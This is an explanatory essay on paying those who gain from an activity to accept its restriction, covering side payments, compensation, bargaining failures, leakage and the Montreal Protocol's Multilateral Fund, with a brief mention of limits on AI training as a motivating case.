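# Paying those who benefit from an activity to accept its restriction

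## What it means to pay for consent

Paying for consent means giving money, or some other benefit, to people, firms or states that would lose from a ban, a cap or a phase-out, so that they accept it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, richer countries have financed poorer countries' switch to other chemicals. Germany has paid the owners of nuclear and coal-fired power stations that it wanted shut. Fisheries authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and Asia have bought boats and fishing licences to retire them.

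The same question has now come up in artificial intelligence (AI). If governments limit the training of the most capable AI systems, the companies that train them and the states that host much of the world's computing capacity would lose a lot, and some could refuse the limits. Payments to them are still mostly proposals or analogies, so the older cases are the main evidence on whether such payments work.

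### A factory told to close

A *restriction* is a ban, phase-out, cap or pause on an activity. A *beneficiary* is a person, firm or state that gains from the activity and would lose under the restriction. In a fishery, the trawler owner is a beneficiary, but the public that gains when fish stocks recover is not.

Suppose a paint factory discharges solvent into a river. It would earn its owner €10 million over the rest of its working life. If it closes, the owner can sell the site and machinery for €3 million, so closure costs the owner €7 million. The town downstream would gain €12 million from a clean river, mostly through cheaper water treatment and less illness.

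Suppose that the factory has a permit that nobody can revoke. The town then has to make an offer. The owner will turn down anything below €7 million, and the town has no reason to pay more than €12 million. At €9 million both come out ahead, the owner by €2 million and the town by €3 million. This is a *side payment*: money or another benefit that one party gives another so that it joins an agreement it would otherwise refuse. (Where in that range the price settles is a matter of bargaining.)

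Suppose instead that parliament can close the factory by statute, and does. A court or an official assessor then sets the sum owed to the owner. It may be the full €7 million, only the €4 million of investment that the owner has not yet recovered, or nothing. This is *compensation*, payment for a loss that a restriction causes, whether or not the loser agreed to the restriction. The owner can dispute the sum, but the factory stays shut during the dispute, whereas an owner who rejects a side payment can keep making paint.

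*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gave lawyers their standard terms for this difference. It calls a legally protected interest an entitlement. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a *liability rule*, someone else may take or destroy the entitlement by paying a value set by the state, even if the holder thinks it was worth more. The same thing can fall under both rules. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, but the government can take the house by compulsory purchase. Similarly, the factory owner can refuse an offer from the town, but has at best a claim to money against parliament.

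A *buyout*, also called a buyback, is payment for permanently giving up equipment, a licence or the right to operate. The term describes what the money buys, so a buyout can be a side payment or compensation. If the town buys the factory's permit from a willing owner and cancels it, the buyout is a side payment.

Real payments often mix compensation with payment for consent. Christian Koenig, a law professor at Bonn, describes one in an article for the legal publisher Lexxion. Germany's coal closure law of August 2020 set final closing dates for power stations that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, and fixed the sums due to their operators. It also authorised the government to settle the terms in a contract with the operators, and parliament approved that contract in January 2021. The money counts as compensation because it is paid for a loss that a statute imposes, but the operators also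 negotiated the payment and agreed to it by contract.

Every such payment depends on an earlier decision about who had the right. If the law had given the townspeople a right to a clean river, the factory would have had to buy their permission to pollute it. It could have offered at most €7 million to do €12 million of damage, so it would have closed without payment. The factory closes under either rule, but the owner is much richer if the factory had the right to pollute. Calabresi and Melamed accept this reasoning only if bargaining costs nothing and everyone knows everything. Otherwise, the side that has to start the negotiation may never manage to, and a town of 40,000 people is harder to organise than one owner. Calabresi and Melamed also note that a society can often reach the same end by either route. It can exempt people from military service and pay them to enlist, or oblige everyone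 to serve and let people buy their way out. Paying a beneficiary to stop is like paying volunteers to enlist, because it assumes the beneficiary was entitled to carry on.

### Winners who could pay, and winners who do

In economics, a policy that makes some people better off and others worse off passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. They need not actually do it. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* traces the test to two articles of 1939. Nicholas Kaldor's example was the repeal in 1846 of the English Corn Laws, which harmed landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. Kaldor considered whether the landlords should be compensated "a political question", on which an economist had no special standing. A change that actually leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off is a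 *Pareto improvement* and would win unanimous support.

The losses include those of people other than the owner. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, measured the loss from closing a firm as the compensation its customers would need for going without the product, plus the compensation its producers would need for earning less elsewhere. Suppose the paint factory's workers would lose €1 million in wages, because their next jobs pay less, and its customers would lose another €1 million. With the owner's loss, the total is €9 million against a gain of €12 million, so the closure passes the test by €3 million, whether or not the town compensates anyone.

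| Gain or loss (€ million) | Town | Owner | Workers | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, no payment | +12 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| Town pays the owner 9 | +3 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Town repays every loser exactly | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row adds up to €3 million, so the Kaldor-Hicks test does not distinguish between them. The last two rows also cost the town the same €9 million. In one, the money goes to the owner, the only party that can keep the factory open, and leaves the owner with a profit. In the other, it covers every loss, so the closure is a Pareto improvement. A town that needs the owner's signature will be tempted by the first option, because it does not need the consent of the workers and customers. Whether a payment secures consent is therefore a separate question from whether it is fair to the losers.

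Hicks thought that actual payment had been rare. Reforms had usually gone through amid a clash of interests, without compensation, and economic progress had in his words "accumulated a roll of victims". He did not conclude that governments should always pay, because that was a question of distribution, on which he saw no principle that everyone could accept. He listed the usual grounds for refusing, which were that the losers do not deserve much consideration or that they ought to have allowed for the risk. Still, he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme of compensation, for fear that people would otherwise reject sound measures because of who got hurt. He also cautioned that the taxes that finance compensation have costs of their own, which may exceed the net gain from a reform if that gain is small. Proposals for buyouts tend to leave this out. If raising €9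 million cost the town's economy a further €3 million, the paint factory would no longer be worth closing on these terms.

Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that the test can approve a change and then approve its reversal. This can happen when a policy raises the total supply of one good and lowers that of another. Before the change, the winners could afford to pay off the losers, and after it, the losers could afford to pay the winners to go back. He proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The contradiction disappears if relative prices stay the same, as cost-benefit studies usually assume. That assumption is safe for a single paint factory but less safe for a phase-out that changes a country's electricity price. Gabriel Lozada, an economist at the University of Utah, argues that in an economy with production, a change can pass Kaldor's version of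 the test even if it makes everyone worse off, so long as some later redistribution could repair the damage. Glick and Lozada (2025), writing about free trade, consider the deeper fault moral, because the harm to workers is often large and lasting and a hypothetical repayment does nothing about it.

Part of this criticism does not apply when payment is actually made. An owner who freely accepts €9 million has shown that the sum covers the loss, so nobody else has to estimate it. Acceptance is evidence only about the losses of the people who were asked.

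### Where the power to refuse comes from

A government that can impose a restriction without difficulty doesn't need to pay for consent, though it may still choose to compensate people. The reason to pay for consent is that someone has the power to refuse, and that power has three main sources.

States can refuse a restriction because they are sovereign. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, apart from rules that have become binding on everyone through custom. A state consents by a formal act such as signature or ratification, and a treaty is invalid if that consent was coerced by the threat or use of force. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, so a treaty that tightens over time may need each party's consent again at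 each step. Other states can still punish a refusing country by shutting it out of their markets, as parties to the North Pacific fur seal treaty threatened to do. *Buybacks in fisheries*, by Squires, Joseph and Groves, treats such sanctions as the counterpart of payment, often necessary but hard to make credible because they can also hurt the countries that impose them.

Firms and individuals inside a state have no such veto over its laws, but many of them own property, and owners can sue. A suit seldom keeps the business running, but it threatens the government with a bill and years of uncertainty, and in some countries with a ruling that the statute is unconstitutional. The strength of the threat depends on what a court would award. When the European Commission opened an investigation into Germany's lignite payments in March 2021, it took the preliminary view that German law gives firms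 no right to be shielded from legal changes and that its protection of property does not extend to expected profits. Yet the payments covered *forgone profit*, the profit a firm would have earned without the restriction. Koenig, whose article grew out of a legal opinion for LEAG, one of the two operators, replies that nobody can judge the payments apart from the closure duties that came with them. If the Commission was right about German law, fear of a lawsuit cannot explain the whole payment, and something else must have given the operators leverage.

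The most likely source is political strength, the ability of an industry to stop or weaken a law before it passes. It comes largely from losses falling on a few people while gains are spread over many. The paint factory's owner stands to lose €7 million and will spend heavily to prevent it. The town stands to gain €12 million, but that is only €300 for each of its 40,000 residents, and few of them will spend an evening campaigning for that. Workers and suppliers may side with the owner, and a local member of parliament may side with them. Political strength is the hardest of the three sources to verify. Treaty membership and lawsuits are on record, but a bill that ministers quietly dropped or never drafted leaves little trace, so claims that a law could not have passed without the money deserve more suspicion.

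### Four cases

The four cases differ in who held the power to refuse and in who found the money.

| Case | Who received the money | Who paid | What the money was for | Refusal the payers had reason to fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, from 1991 | Developing countries, for projects in their industries | Industrialised countries | Investment, technical advice and training to meet the treaty's obligations | Sovereignty: staying outside the treaty |
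| German nuclear phase-out | Owners of nuclear power stations | The German federal government | Electricity they could no longer generate, and investments that early closure had made worthless | Property law: lawsuits |
| German coal phase-out | Owners of lignite and hard-coal power stations | The German federal government | Closing earlier than they would have done otherwise | Property law and political strength: lawsuits, and resistance to the closure law |
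| Fishing buyouts | Owners of boats, licences and gear | Mostly governments; in some schemes the fishers who remained | Leaving the fishery for good | Mainly political strength: resistance to cuts in the fleet |

The last column is partly inferred from what each group was in a position to do. The Multilateral Fund describes its purpose as helping developing countries meet their obligations, but one would expect that description whether or not its donors also worried that some countries would stay out. The entry for fishing is the least certain. Squires and colleagues explain buyouts mainly by excess fishing capacity, depleted stocks and disputes over who gets what, and they say little about any veto. They note, however, that a country that buys out its own boats may achieve little if foreign boats keep fishing the same stock, so sovereignty also matters for tuna and other species that cross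 borders.

Fishing also comes closest to Kaldor's idea of winners compensating losers. In some fishing schemes, the boat owners who stay pay those who leave, through a loan that the remaining owners repay with fees on the fish they land. Most of the other payments come from a treasury, and the taxpayers who fund them are only loosely the people who gain.

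## How large a payment must be, and why bargains fail

The paint factory's owner held either an irrevocable permit or no defence against a closure law. Most negotiations fall between these extremes. If the other side refuses a deal, the government may impose the restriction anyway, or it may lose the vote or the lawsuit. Neither side knows which will happen, so the price of a deal depends on how likely each outcome seems.

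### The range both sides accept

Suppose that closing a chemical plant would cost its owner a loss *L* of 10 and bring the public a gain *B* of 15 (all sums in € million). If the owner turns down a payment, the government will try to close the plant by law, and its chance *p* of succeeding is 0.6. The owner would then receive compensation *C* of 4, and the government would spend a further *K* of 1 on litigation and delay. (In this example *K* arises only if the law passes. A government that also had to bear it after a defeat would pay slightly more for a deal.)

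An owner who accepts a payment *P* ends up with *P* − *L*. An owner who refuses loses nothing if the law fails and *L* − *C* if it passes, so refusing costs *p*(*L* − *C*) on average. This average result is the owner's *outside option*, what a party can expect if it refuses the bargain. Accepting is at least as good when

*P* ≥ (1 − *p*)*L* + *pC*

which here means 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The government gets *B* − *P* from a deal and, on average, *p*(*B* − *C* − *K*) from a refusal. It therefore gains from a deal as long as

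*P* ≤ (1 − *p*)*B* + *p*(*C* + *K*)

which means 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 5 = 9. Any payment between 6.4 and 9 suits both sides. With a stronger threat, the whole range moves down.

| Chance that the government can impose closure | Least the owner accepts | Most the government offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 6 |

At a chance of 0.9, the owner will accept 4.6 for a loss of 10, so a payment accepted under threat can be smaller than the loss.

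The threat lowers the owner's minimum only because *C* is smaller than *L*. If the courts would award the full 10, the minimum stays at 10 however strong the government is, so the law on compensation affects the price even when nobody sues. The government must also be willing to carry out the threat, and it would not be if *C* + *K* exceeded *B*.

Because settling saves both sides the cost of a fight, they can agree to a closure that fails the Kaldor-Hicks test. Suppose the public's gain were only 9, less than the owner's loss. The government would still offer up to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, and the owner would still accept 6.4.

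The calculation assumes that both sides care only about average results and that they agree on *p*. If the owner estimates the government's chance at 0.2, the owner wants at least 8.8. If the government estimates it at 0.9, it offers at most 6. No price satisfies both, although a deal would benefit both if they shared either estimate.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, gives an example of such a range. A cattle-raiser who must pay for trampled crops owes a farmer $3 a year, but the farmer clears only $2 a year from the field. Any payment between $2 and $3 for leaving the field unplanted makes both better off, and the exact figure depends on how shrewdly they bargain. In a variant where the farmer has to pay the cattle-raiser to prevent the damage, the farmer never pays more than the $9 a year a fence would cost. Coase noted that the cattle-raiser might enlarge the herd beforehand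 to win a larger payment, but he treated this as a temporary tactic.

Up to that point Coase had assumed that bargaining costs nothing. He called the assumption very unrealistic and dropped it, listing the work of finding the other party, negotiating, drafting a contract and checking that people keep to it. At *p* = 0.6 the chemical plant's owner and the government have 2.6 to share. If that work costs them more than 2.6 in total, they will not reach a deal.

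### Several payers

A government can spend public money on behalf of everyone who gains from a restriction, but states that gain from a restriction abroad have no common treasury, and each can wait for the others to pay.

Suppose ten states would each gain 1.5 from closing the plant, none of them can force it to close, and the owner asks for 11. Seven states cannot cover the price, because their gains total only 10.5. Eight states can cover it by paying 1.375 each, which leaves each with a net gain of 0.125. The other two gain 1.5 each and pay nothing. Neither has a reason to join, because a ninth contributor would pay about 1.22 for a closure that would happen anyway. Every state would prefer to be one of the two that don't pay, but if more than two hold out, the plant stays open, even though closing it would give the ten states a combined gain of 15 for a price of 11.

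Economists who study treaties use much the same reasoning. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, call a group of signatories profitable if every member does better than it would with no cooperation at all. They call it stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In their basic model, all countries decide at the same time whether to sign a single agreement. The signatories then act as one player, and a country that leaves assumes that the rest will stay. Stable groups exist in this model, but they are usually small. Scott Barrett let the signatories choose their emissions before everyone else, and he too found small groups. The result depends on the assumed cost of cutting emissions. The proofs cover identical countries, though simulations with unequal countries largely agree with them.

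Carraro and Siniscalco argue that side payments can enlarge the group of cooperating countries, but only if the countries that pay are committed to cooperating. The likely reason is that each new member makes quitting more tempting for the others, by increasing the benefits they could enjoy for free. With enough commitment, payments can bring in every country, according to their earlier *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993). Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, also start from a group of countries that can commit, and look for the conditions under which the gains from cooperation finance payments to the rest. Both results depend on commitment, which is the hardest part to get. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, remarks that donors had built up large arrears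 under the treaties that provide for transfers, including the Montreal Protocol.

Another way to hold a group together is to tie the restriction to a benefit that outsiders can't share. Carraro and Siniscalco's example is joint research whose results stay mostly among the signatories. A country that quits the restriction then loses the technology too. But the technology gives each member less of an advantage as more countries get it, so the members may prefer to keep some willing countries out.

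Within a country, the state can make everyone who gains contribute. Regulators retired about a third of the trawling capacity off the American Pacific coast in 2003, mostly with borrowed money. *Who benefits from capacity reduction programs* (Strabo, Reimer and Sanchirico, 2026) reports that a referendum approved the scheme by 85% and that all the remaining trawlers then owed a fee on their landings, so none could keep fishing and leave the others to pay. Public money can discourage such contributions. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* reports anecdotal evidence that Norwegian boat owners had a preliminary plan to finance a buyout themselves, but shelved it once the authorities turned out to be willing to pay.

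### Hold-outs

Having several sellers creates a different problem if the payer needs all of them to agree. A *hold-out* is a party that delays or refuses consent to obtain a larger payment. Suppose five people jointly hold the plant's permit, each would lose 2 from closure, and the government needs all five signatures. If it pays the first four 2.5 each, it has spent 10 that it cannot recover, and it still cannot close the plant. The fifth holder can then ask for almost 15, since closure is still worth 15 to the government. Each holder would therefore like to sign last, and a government that expects this may never start buying signatures.

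The government can avoid paying for an incomplete set by making every contract conditional on all five signing, but the holders can still quarrel over the surplus. If each insists on 4, they want a total of 20 for a closure worth only 15. Compulsory purchase solves the problem more thoroughly because it removes each holder's veto. States can't do this to one another, so a country whose signature a treaty needs can hold out for a high price. Holdouts are much less of a risk when the payer needs only some of the sellers. A fisheries authority that wants to retire a third of a fleet can pass over an owner who asks too much.

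Three parties can fail to settle even without a veto. Medema (2020), a survey of sixty years of argument over Coase's result, retells an example in which factories A and B both pollute firm C. Together the three can earn at most $40,000. A and B can earn $15,000 as a pair, A and C $31,000, and B and C $36,000. To stop every pair from breaking away, the three shares would have to total at least $41,000, half the sum of the pairs' earnings. That is more than the three can earn, so under any split some pair can do better by leaving, and bargaining keeps moving from one proposed deal to another.

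This failure seems less common than ordinary holding out. It can happen only if A and B earn more as a pair than the $11,000 they earn separately, since otherwise C could settle with each in turn. Medema cites a later calculation that the bargain still works five times in six if all payoffs are equally likely. Coase replied that the parties would sign binding contracts with penalties for leaving, but this helps only where somebody can enforce the penalties.

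### Hidden losses

The discussion so far has assumed that the payer knows what the owner would lose. Usually only the owner knows, and the owner has good reason to exaggerate. Suppose that a government cannot force a plant to close, values closure at 15, and thinks the owner's loss is equally likely to be 6 or 12. If it offers 12, the owner accepts in either case and the government gains 3. If it offers 6, it gains 9 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 4.5. It therefore offers 6. Half the time the owner refuses, and the plant stays open even though closure was worth more to the government than the owner would have lost.

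This example reflects a general result that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each have private information about what an item is worth to them, and neither can be sure that a trade would benefit both, no way of bargaining reliably completes every worthwhile trade. Medema considers private information fatal to the claim that people will always bargain their way to the best outcome. He also reports a later finding that the outcome of bargaining tends to favour whoever initially holds the right, so too much pollution remains if polluters hold it.

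With many sellers, the payer often posts a single price. If five boat owners would lose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 by giving up fishing, three of them sell at a price of 6. The authority spends 18 to cover losses of 12, and the other two boats keep fishing. It may also have bought the wrong boats, since the owners who lose least by selling tend to be those who catch least. *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* found this pattern in several programmes. Authorities often bought boats that were old, in need of repair and poor at catching fish, and many of the owners were about to retire anyway.

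A *reverse auction*, in which sellers bid the payment they would accept and the lowest bids win, gives owners a reason to ask for less. It works only if the authority compares bids by how much of the unwanted activity each would remove. If it scores them per boat or per tonne of hull, idle boats win, because their owners give up almost nothing. On the American Pacific coast, regulators divided each boat's past fishing revenue by its owner's bid and accepted the highest ratios until the $46 million budget ran out. They bought 91 of the 108 boats on offer. An auction does not remove overpayment entirely, because owners who are paid what they bid have a reason to bid somewhat above their true loss. It also needs enough sellers to compete, so a government that wants to close one particular plant cannot use one.

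### Keeping promises for years

Many restrictions have to last for decades, and each side has to trust the other for as long as the deal runs. Suppose that closing the plant costs the owner 1 a year and brings the government 1.5 a year for ten years, which gives the same totals of 10 and 15 if we ignore interest. Suppose also that the government cannot impose closure and that the price is 12. If the government pays the 12 at the start, the owner can reopen a year later and keep the money. If it promises to pay at the end, the owner has to trust a future government to keep the promise.

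The government and the owner can instead agree on 1.2 a year, payable only while the plant stays shut. An owner who reopens then earns 1 a year but gives up 1.2, and a government that stops paying saves 1.2 a year but loses 1.5. Both do better by keeping to the agreement, and neither ever has more than a year's money at risk.

Instalments only partly solve the problem. Once the owner demolishes the plant, the government can stop paying without risking its reopening, so an owner will want the money before destroying equipment. If the market improves and the plant could earn 2 a year, an instalment of 1.2 will no longer keep it shut. And if the agreement has a fixed last year, the side that moves last in that year loses nothing by cheating. If the other side expects this, cooperation can break down in the last year and then in each earlier one.

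A promise of future compensation is weakest when accepting the restriction takes away the recipients' power to insist on payment. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, distinguish people who lose income from people who lose political power. A group that loses income but stays powerful can later use that power to claim a share of the gains, so it has little reason to block the change. A group that loses power can't do this, so it resists even a change that would leave plenty to share. The argument assumes that today's government can't bind tomorrow's. On this reasoning, a mining region that will have fewer voters once the mines close should prefer cash or an enforceable contract to a generous promise.

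Uncertainty about who will lose adds to the difficulty. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority. Suppose 100 voters face a reform that gives each winner 1 and takes 1 from each loser. Forty voters know that they will win. Of the other 60, 20 will win and 40 will lose, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose a third, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If it had passed, 60 people would have gained and would have voted to keep it. A promise to compensate the losers might change the first vote if the 60 believed it. But after the reform, the winners would be the majority and would gain by breaking the promise. The argument assumes that voters weigh only their own average gain and that nobody can guarantee the payment in advance.

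### Leakage

A payment can secure the agreed restriction and still achieve little if the restricted activity grows among those the restriction does not cover, which is called *leakage*. If a quarter of the chemical plant's pollution reappears elsewhere, the public's gain falls from 15 to 11.25, and at *p* = 0.6 the most the government will offer falls from 9 to 7.5. If the gain falls below 8.5, the government will offer less than the owner's minimum of 6.4.

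*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad 2012) reports that most estimates for climate policy put leakage, the resulting rise in emissions elsewhere, at 5 to 25 per cent of the emissions that participating countries cut. One study that allowed firms to enter and leave the market found that leakage could reach 130 per cent, which would mean the policy raises total emissions. Leakage happens through world prices. If a coalition of countries burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. Mining less coal raises the price, so other countries mine more.

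Harstad proposes that the coalition buy foreign coal deposits and leave them in the ground. In his model the coalition acts as one buyer, only its members care about the climate, and fuel trades on a single world market. Countries first trade deposits, the coalition then sets its climate policy, and the fuel market clears last. Suppose coal would sell for $100 a tonne once the coalition has cut its own mining, and each tonne burned does the coalition $30 of harm. A foreign deposit that costs $95 a tonne to mine would earn its owner only $5 a tonne, so the owner will sell it for slightly more than that, and the coalition avoids $30 of harm a tonne. The coalition gains from buying any deposit that costs between $70 and $100 a tonne to mine.

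These purchases also stop the leakage. Normally, when the coalition mines less and the price rises to $100, other countries open mines that were unprofitable before. But in this case the coalition already owns those deposits, and the remaining foreign deposits cost less than $70 to mine, so their owners were going to use them anyway. The coalition can therefore cut its own mining without anyone replacing it. It does not need to tax its own consumption, so the price of coal is the same everywhere and industry has no reason to move abroad. In the model, this is the best possible outcome for the world as a whole, even though some countries never join. Harstad applies the same reasoning to tropical forests. A boycott lowers the price of timber and attracts other buyers, whereas paying to preserve the forests that are only just worth logging does not.

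The result rests on strong assumptions. A coalition that imports coal would like a low price and one that exports it would like a high price, and either motive would distort its climate policy. In the model this motive disappears because countries trade deposits until each mines exactly what it burns, which is far from how the coal trade works. Harstad adds that it would be enough if the coalition had no interest in moving the price, for example because it had already fixed its imports by agreement. He also notes that owners would search harder for new deposits if they could sell them, even to a buyer who would leave them unmined. A state might later nationalise a deposit sold on its territory, so a coalition that feared this would do better to lease deposits than to buy them. Mongabay's *Want to stop climate change buy fossil fuel deposits* (2012) similarly suggested paying an annual rent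 instead of a lump sum for Ecuador's Yasuní-ITT initiative, which sought foreign money for leaving oil under a national park.

Free-riding can also undermine these bargains. If several countries suffer from the emissions and cannot coordinate, each may find a share of a deposit not worth buying, and the deposit stays in use. Paying outsiders also makes staying outside the coalition more attractive. In Harstad's model of identical countries with simple cost curves, the stable coalition has three members when deposits are not traded. If the coalition has to cover each outsider's whole loss, including the loss to its fuel users, the number falls to two. If it has to compensate only the fuel producers, the payment is smaller, and every country may join, provided that demand for fuel responds little to price compared with supply.

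## Paying developing countries' added costs: the Multilateral Fund

Harstad's model shows when a coalition gains by paying outsiders, but not whether governments would actually make or accept such payments. The treaty on the ozone layer tested both in 1990, when China and India, the world's two most populous countries, had not yet joined.

### India and China stay out

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 mainly to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. CFCs carry chlorine high into the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s.

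The treaty gave developing countries easier terms. Those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person a year, called *Article 5 countries*, could delay each control by ten years. In the meantime, their consumption could rise up to that limit. The treaty also mentioned aid and access to substitutes, but it specified no amount and created no fund.

India and China did not sign the Montreal Protocol. Both countries made their own CFCs, used only a few hundredths of a kilogram per person a year, and expected millions of households to buy their first refrigerator. Their governments objected that rich countries had done nearly all the damage to the ozone layer, and that the substitutes would be more expensive and would belong to a few Western and Japanese companies.

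The treaty's members had good reason to want India and China to join. The two countries had about 1.9 billion people, and at 0.3 kilograms per person they would have used 570,000 tonnes a year, more than half of the roughly one million tonnes the world made in 1986. Joining would have required them to stop at that level and later cut back, when they otherwise had no limit.

### The London bargain

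At their June 1990 meeting in London, the parties agreed to end CFC use altogether, by 2000 in industrialised countries and ten years later in Article 5 countries. According to the short treaty history in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), they also added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list of controlled substances. Developing countries therefore had to do much more than the 1987 text had required.

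In return, the industrialised countries created the Multilateral Fund. They promised that its money would be additional to existing aid and that they would help transfer substitute technology on fair terms. The first budget was $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. The extra money was understood to be a side payment for China and India.

The United States nearly prevented the fund's creation. The administration of George H. W. Bush opposed new money until a few weeks before the meeting, largely because it feared that an ozone fund would become the model for a far more expensive one for climate change. The amended treaty therefore specifies that the arrangement does not prejudge how responses to other environmental problems will be financed. A payer that expects many similar demands has reason to refuse even a small one, such as this fund's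 $240 million over three years.

India and its allies won a clause in the amended Article 5 under which developing countries' ability to meet their obligations depends on the promised money and technology. A country that has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because the help fell short may notify the treaty's secretariat. The parties then have to discuss the case, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings over it until they do. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

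### From a national plan to a payment

China's CFC factories are a good case to trace through the system because the sums were large and part of the result was later reversed.

A government first draws up a national plan that records who makes and uses the chemicals and how it intends to end their production and use. A small government office, the National Ozone Unit, usually does this work, and the Fund pays for it. An implementing agency then turns the plan into projects. *Ambitious Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund for Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (Dreyfus, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists four such agencies: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme, the UN Environment Programme and the UN Industrial Development Organization. The agency submits each project to the Fund's Executive Committee, whose secretariat checks the costs first.

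China worked with the World Bank to phase out its CFC production. By the late 1990s China was the world's largest producer, at around 50,000 tonnes a year. Most of its plants were going to close, so there was little new equipment to price. The cost was mainly forgone profit, plus payments to workers and the expense of dismantling the plants. Forgone profit has to be estimated from how many more years a plant would have run and the price its product would have sold for, and the parties to a negotiation will disagree about both. In March 1999 the committee and China settled on $150 million for ending all CFC production by 2010.

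That comes to about $3 for each kilogram of annual output. India's producers, who made about 22,600 tonnes a year, received $82 million under a similar agreement later that year, or about $3.60 a kilogram. The prices are close enough to suggest that the first deal served as a benchmark for the second.

The agreement lowered the ceiling on production each year, and the Fund paid China each annual instalment only after outside auditors had confirmed that the factories had stayed under the previous ceiling. China ended production in mid-2007, two and a half years early, apart from small quantities for medical inhalers.

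In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Somebody was apparently making the gas outside the factories that the auditors visited.

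Dreyfus and colleagues report that the Executive Committee's remedies included a cut of $252.7 million in funding it had already agreed. It could do so because China was still due payments for a later group of chemicals, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are weaker ozone destroyers that had replaced CFCs in many uses. The Fund had already paid the $150 million for closing the CFC plants, so it would have had nothing left to withhold if it had dealt with China only once.

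### What the incremental cost leaves out

The amended treaty obliges the Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance. An *incremental cost* is the extra cost of complying with a restriction rather than carrying on as before. The word "agreed" limits this obligation, because the recipient and the committee must settle which costs count, and the committee has written detailed rules that exclude many of them.

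Most projects convert a factory instead of closing it. One invented refrigerator maker uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year and is 15 per cent foreign-owned. Its new equipment costs $700,000, of which $100,000 goes on extra capacity. The substitute chemicals and parts cost another $160,000 a year. In this example, the rules for its industry cover one year of those running costs. The ceiling of $13.76 per kilogram is real, and the committee adopted it for household refrigerators in 1995.

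| Step | Amount ($) |
|---|---|
| New equipment | 700,000 |
| Less the part that expands the factory | −100,000 |
| Plus one year of dearer chemicals and parts | +160,000 |
| Less 15% for the foreign owner's share | −114,000 |
| Grant | 646,000 |
| Ceiling (50,000 kg × $13.76) | 688,000 |

The grant is below the ceiling, so the factory gets all of it. But even without the expansion, the switch costs the factory $1.4 million over five years, and the grant covers 46 per cent of that.

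Most of the shortfall comes from running costs. Dreyfus and colleagues estimated the cost of a programme to make household refrigerators more energy-efficient while factories change their refrigerant. Upgrading 112 production lines would cost about $17 million. Covering the manufacturers' higher production costs for two years would raise the total to $130 million. Those production costs are only about $2.70 per refrigerator, but the lines make 21 million refrigerators a year. The number of years the Fund agrees to cover can therefore affect the total far more than the price of the machinery.

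Some of the exclusions are easy to defend. Donors did not want to subsidise multinational companies or pay for a factory's growth, and a factory built after the Fund's cut-off date gets nothing. The rules also subtract savings, so a firm whose new process uses cheaper materials receives less. Governments bear other costs that are left out. In July 2026 the treaty's expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), told delegates that their figures for training refrigeration technicians did not include certification, licensing, safety standards or the right equipment, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. Cuba and several Pacific islands complained that a small country needs much the same laws and training as a large one but has very little consumption to spread the cost over.

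The calculation also mostly leaves out the losses of workers and customers, though the Chinese closure made some provision for workers. A household that pays more for a refrigerator gets no compensation. The Fund pays those whose cooperation it needs, like the town that pays only the paint factory's owner.

Recipients accepted this partly because they had ten extra years, during which substitutes became cheaper and better. Conversion also left many firms with newer machinery than they could have bought on their own. Refusing had disadvantages too, and the trade rules added to them.

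### Fourteen votes

The London bargain also settled who would decide what counts as an agreed cost. Donors would have preferred to run the money through the World Bank, where a country's votes depend largely on how much capital it has put in. Developing countries wanted control over a fund meant to persuade them to accept restrictions. The two sides compromised on an Executive Committee with seven members from Article 5 countries and seven from the others.

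The committee tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority among both the donors and the recipients. Each group has seven members, so four members of either group can block any project, cost rule or penalty, even if the other ten members vote for it. The committee cut China's funding under these rules, and the decision would have failed if four developing countries had opposed it.

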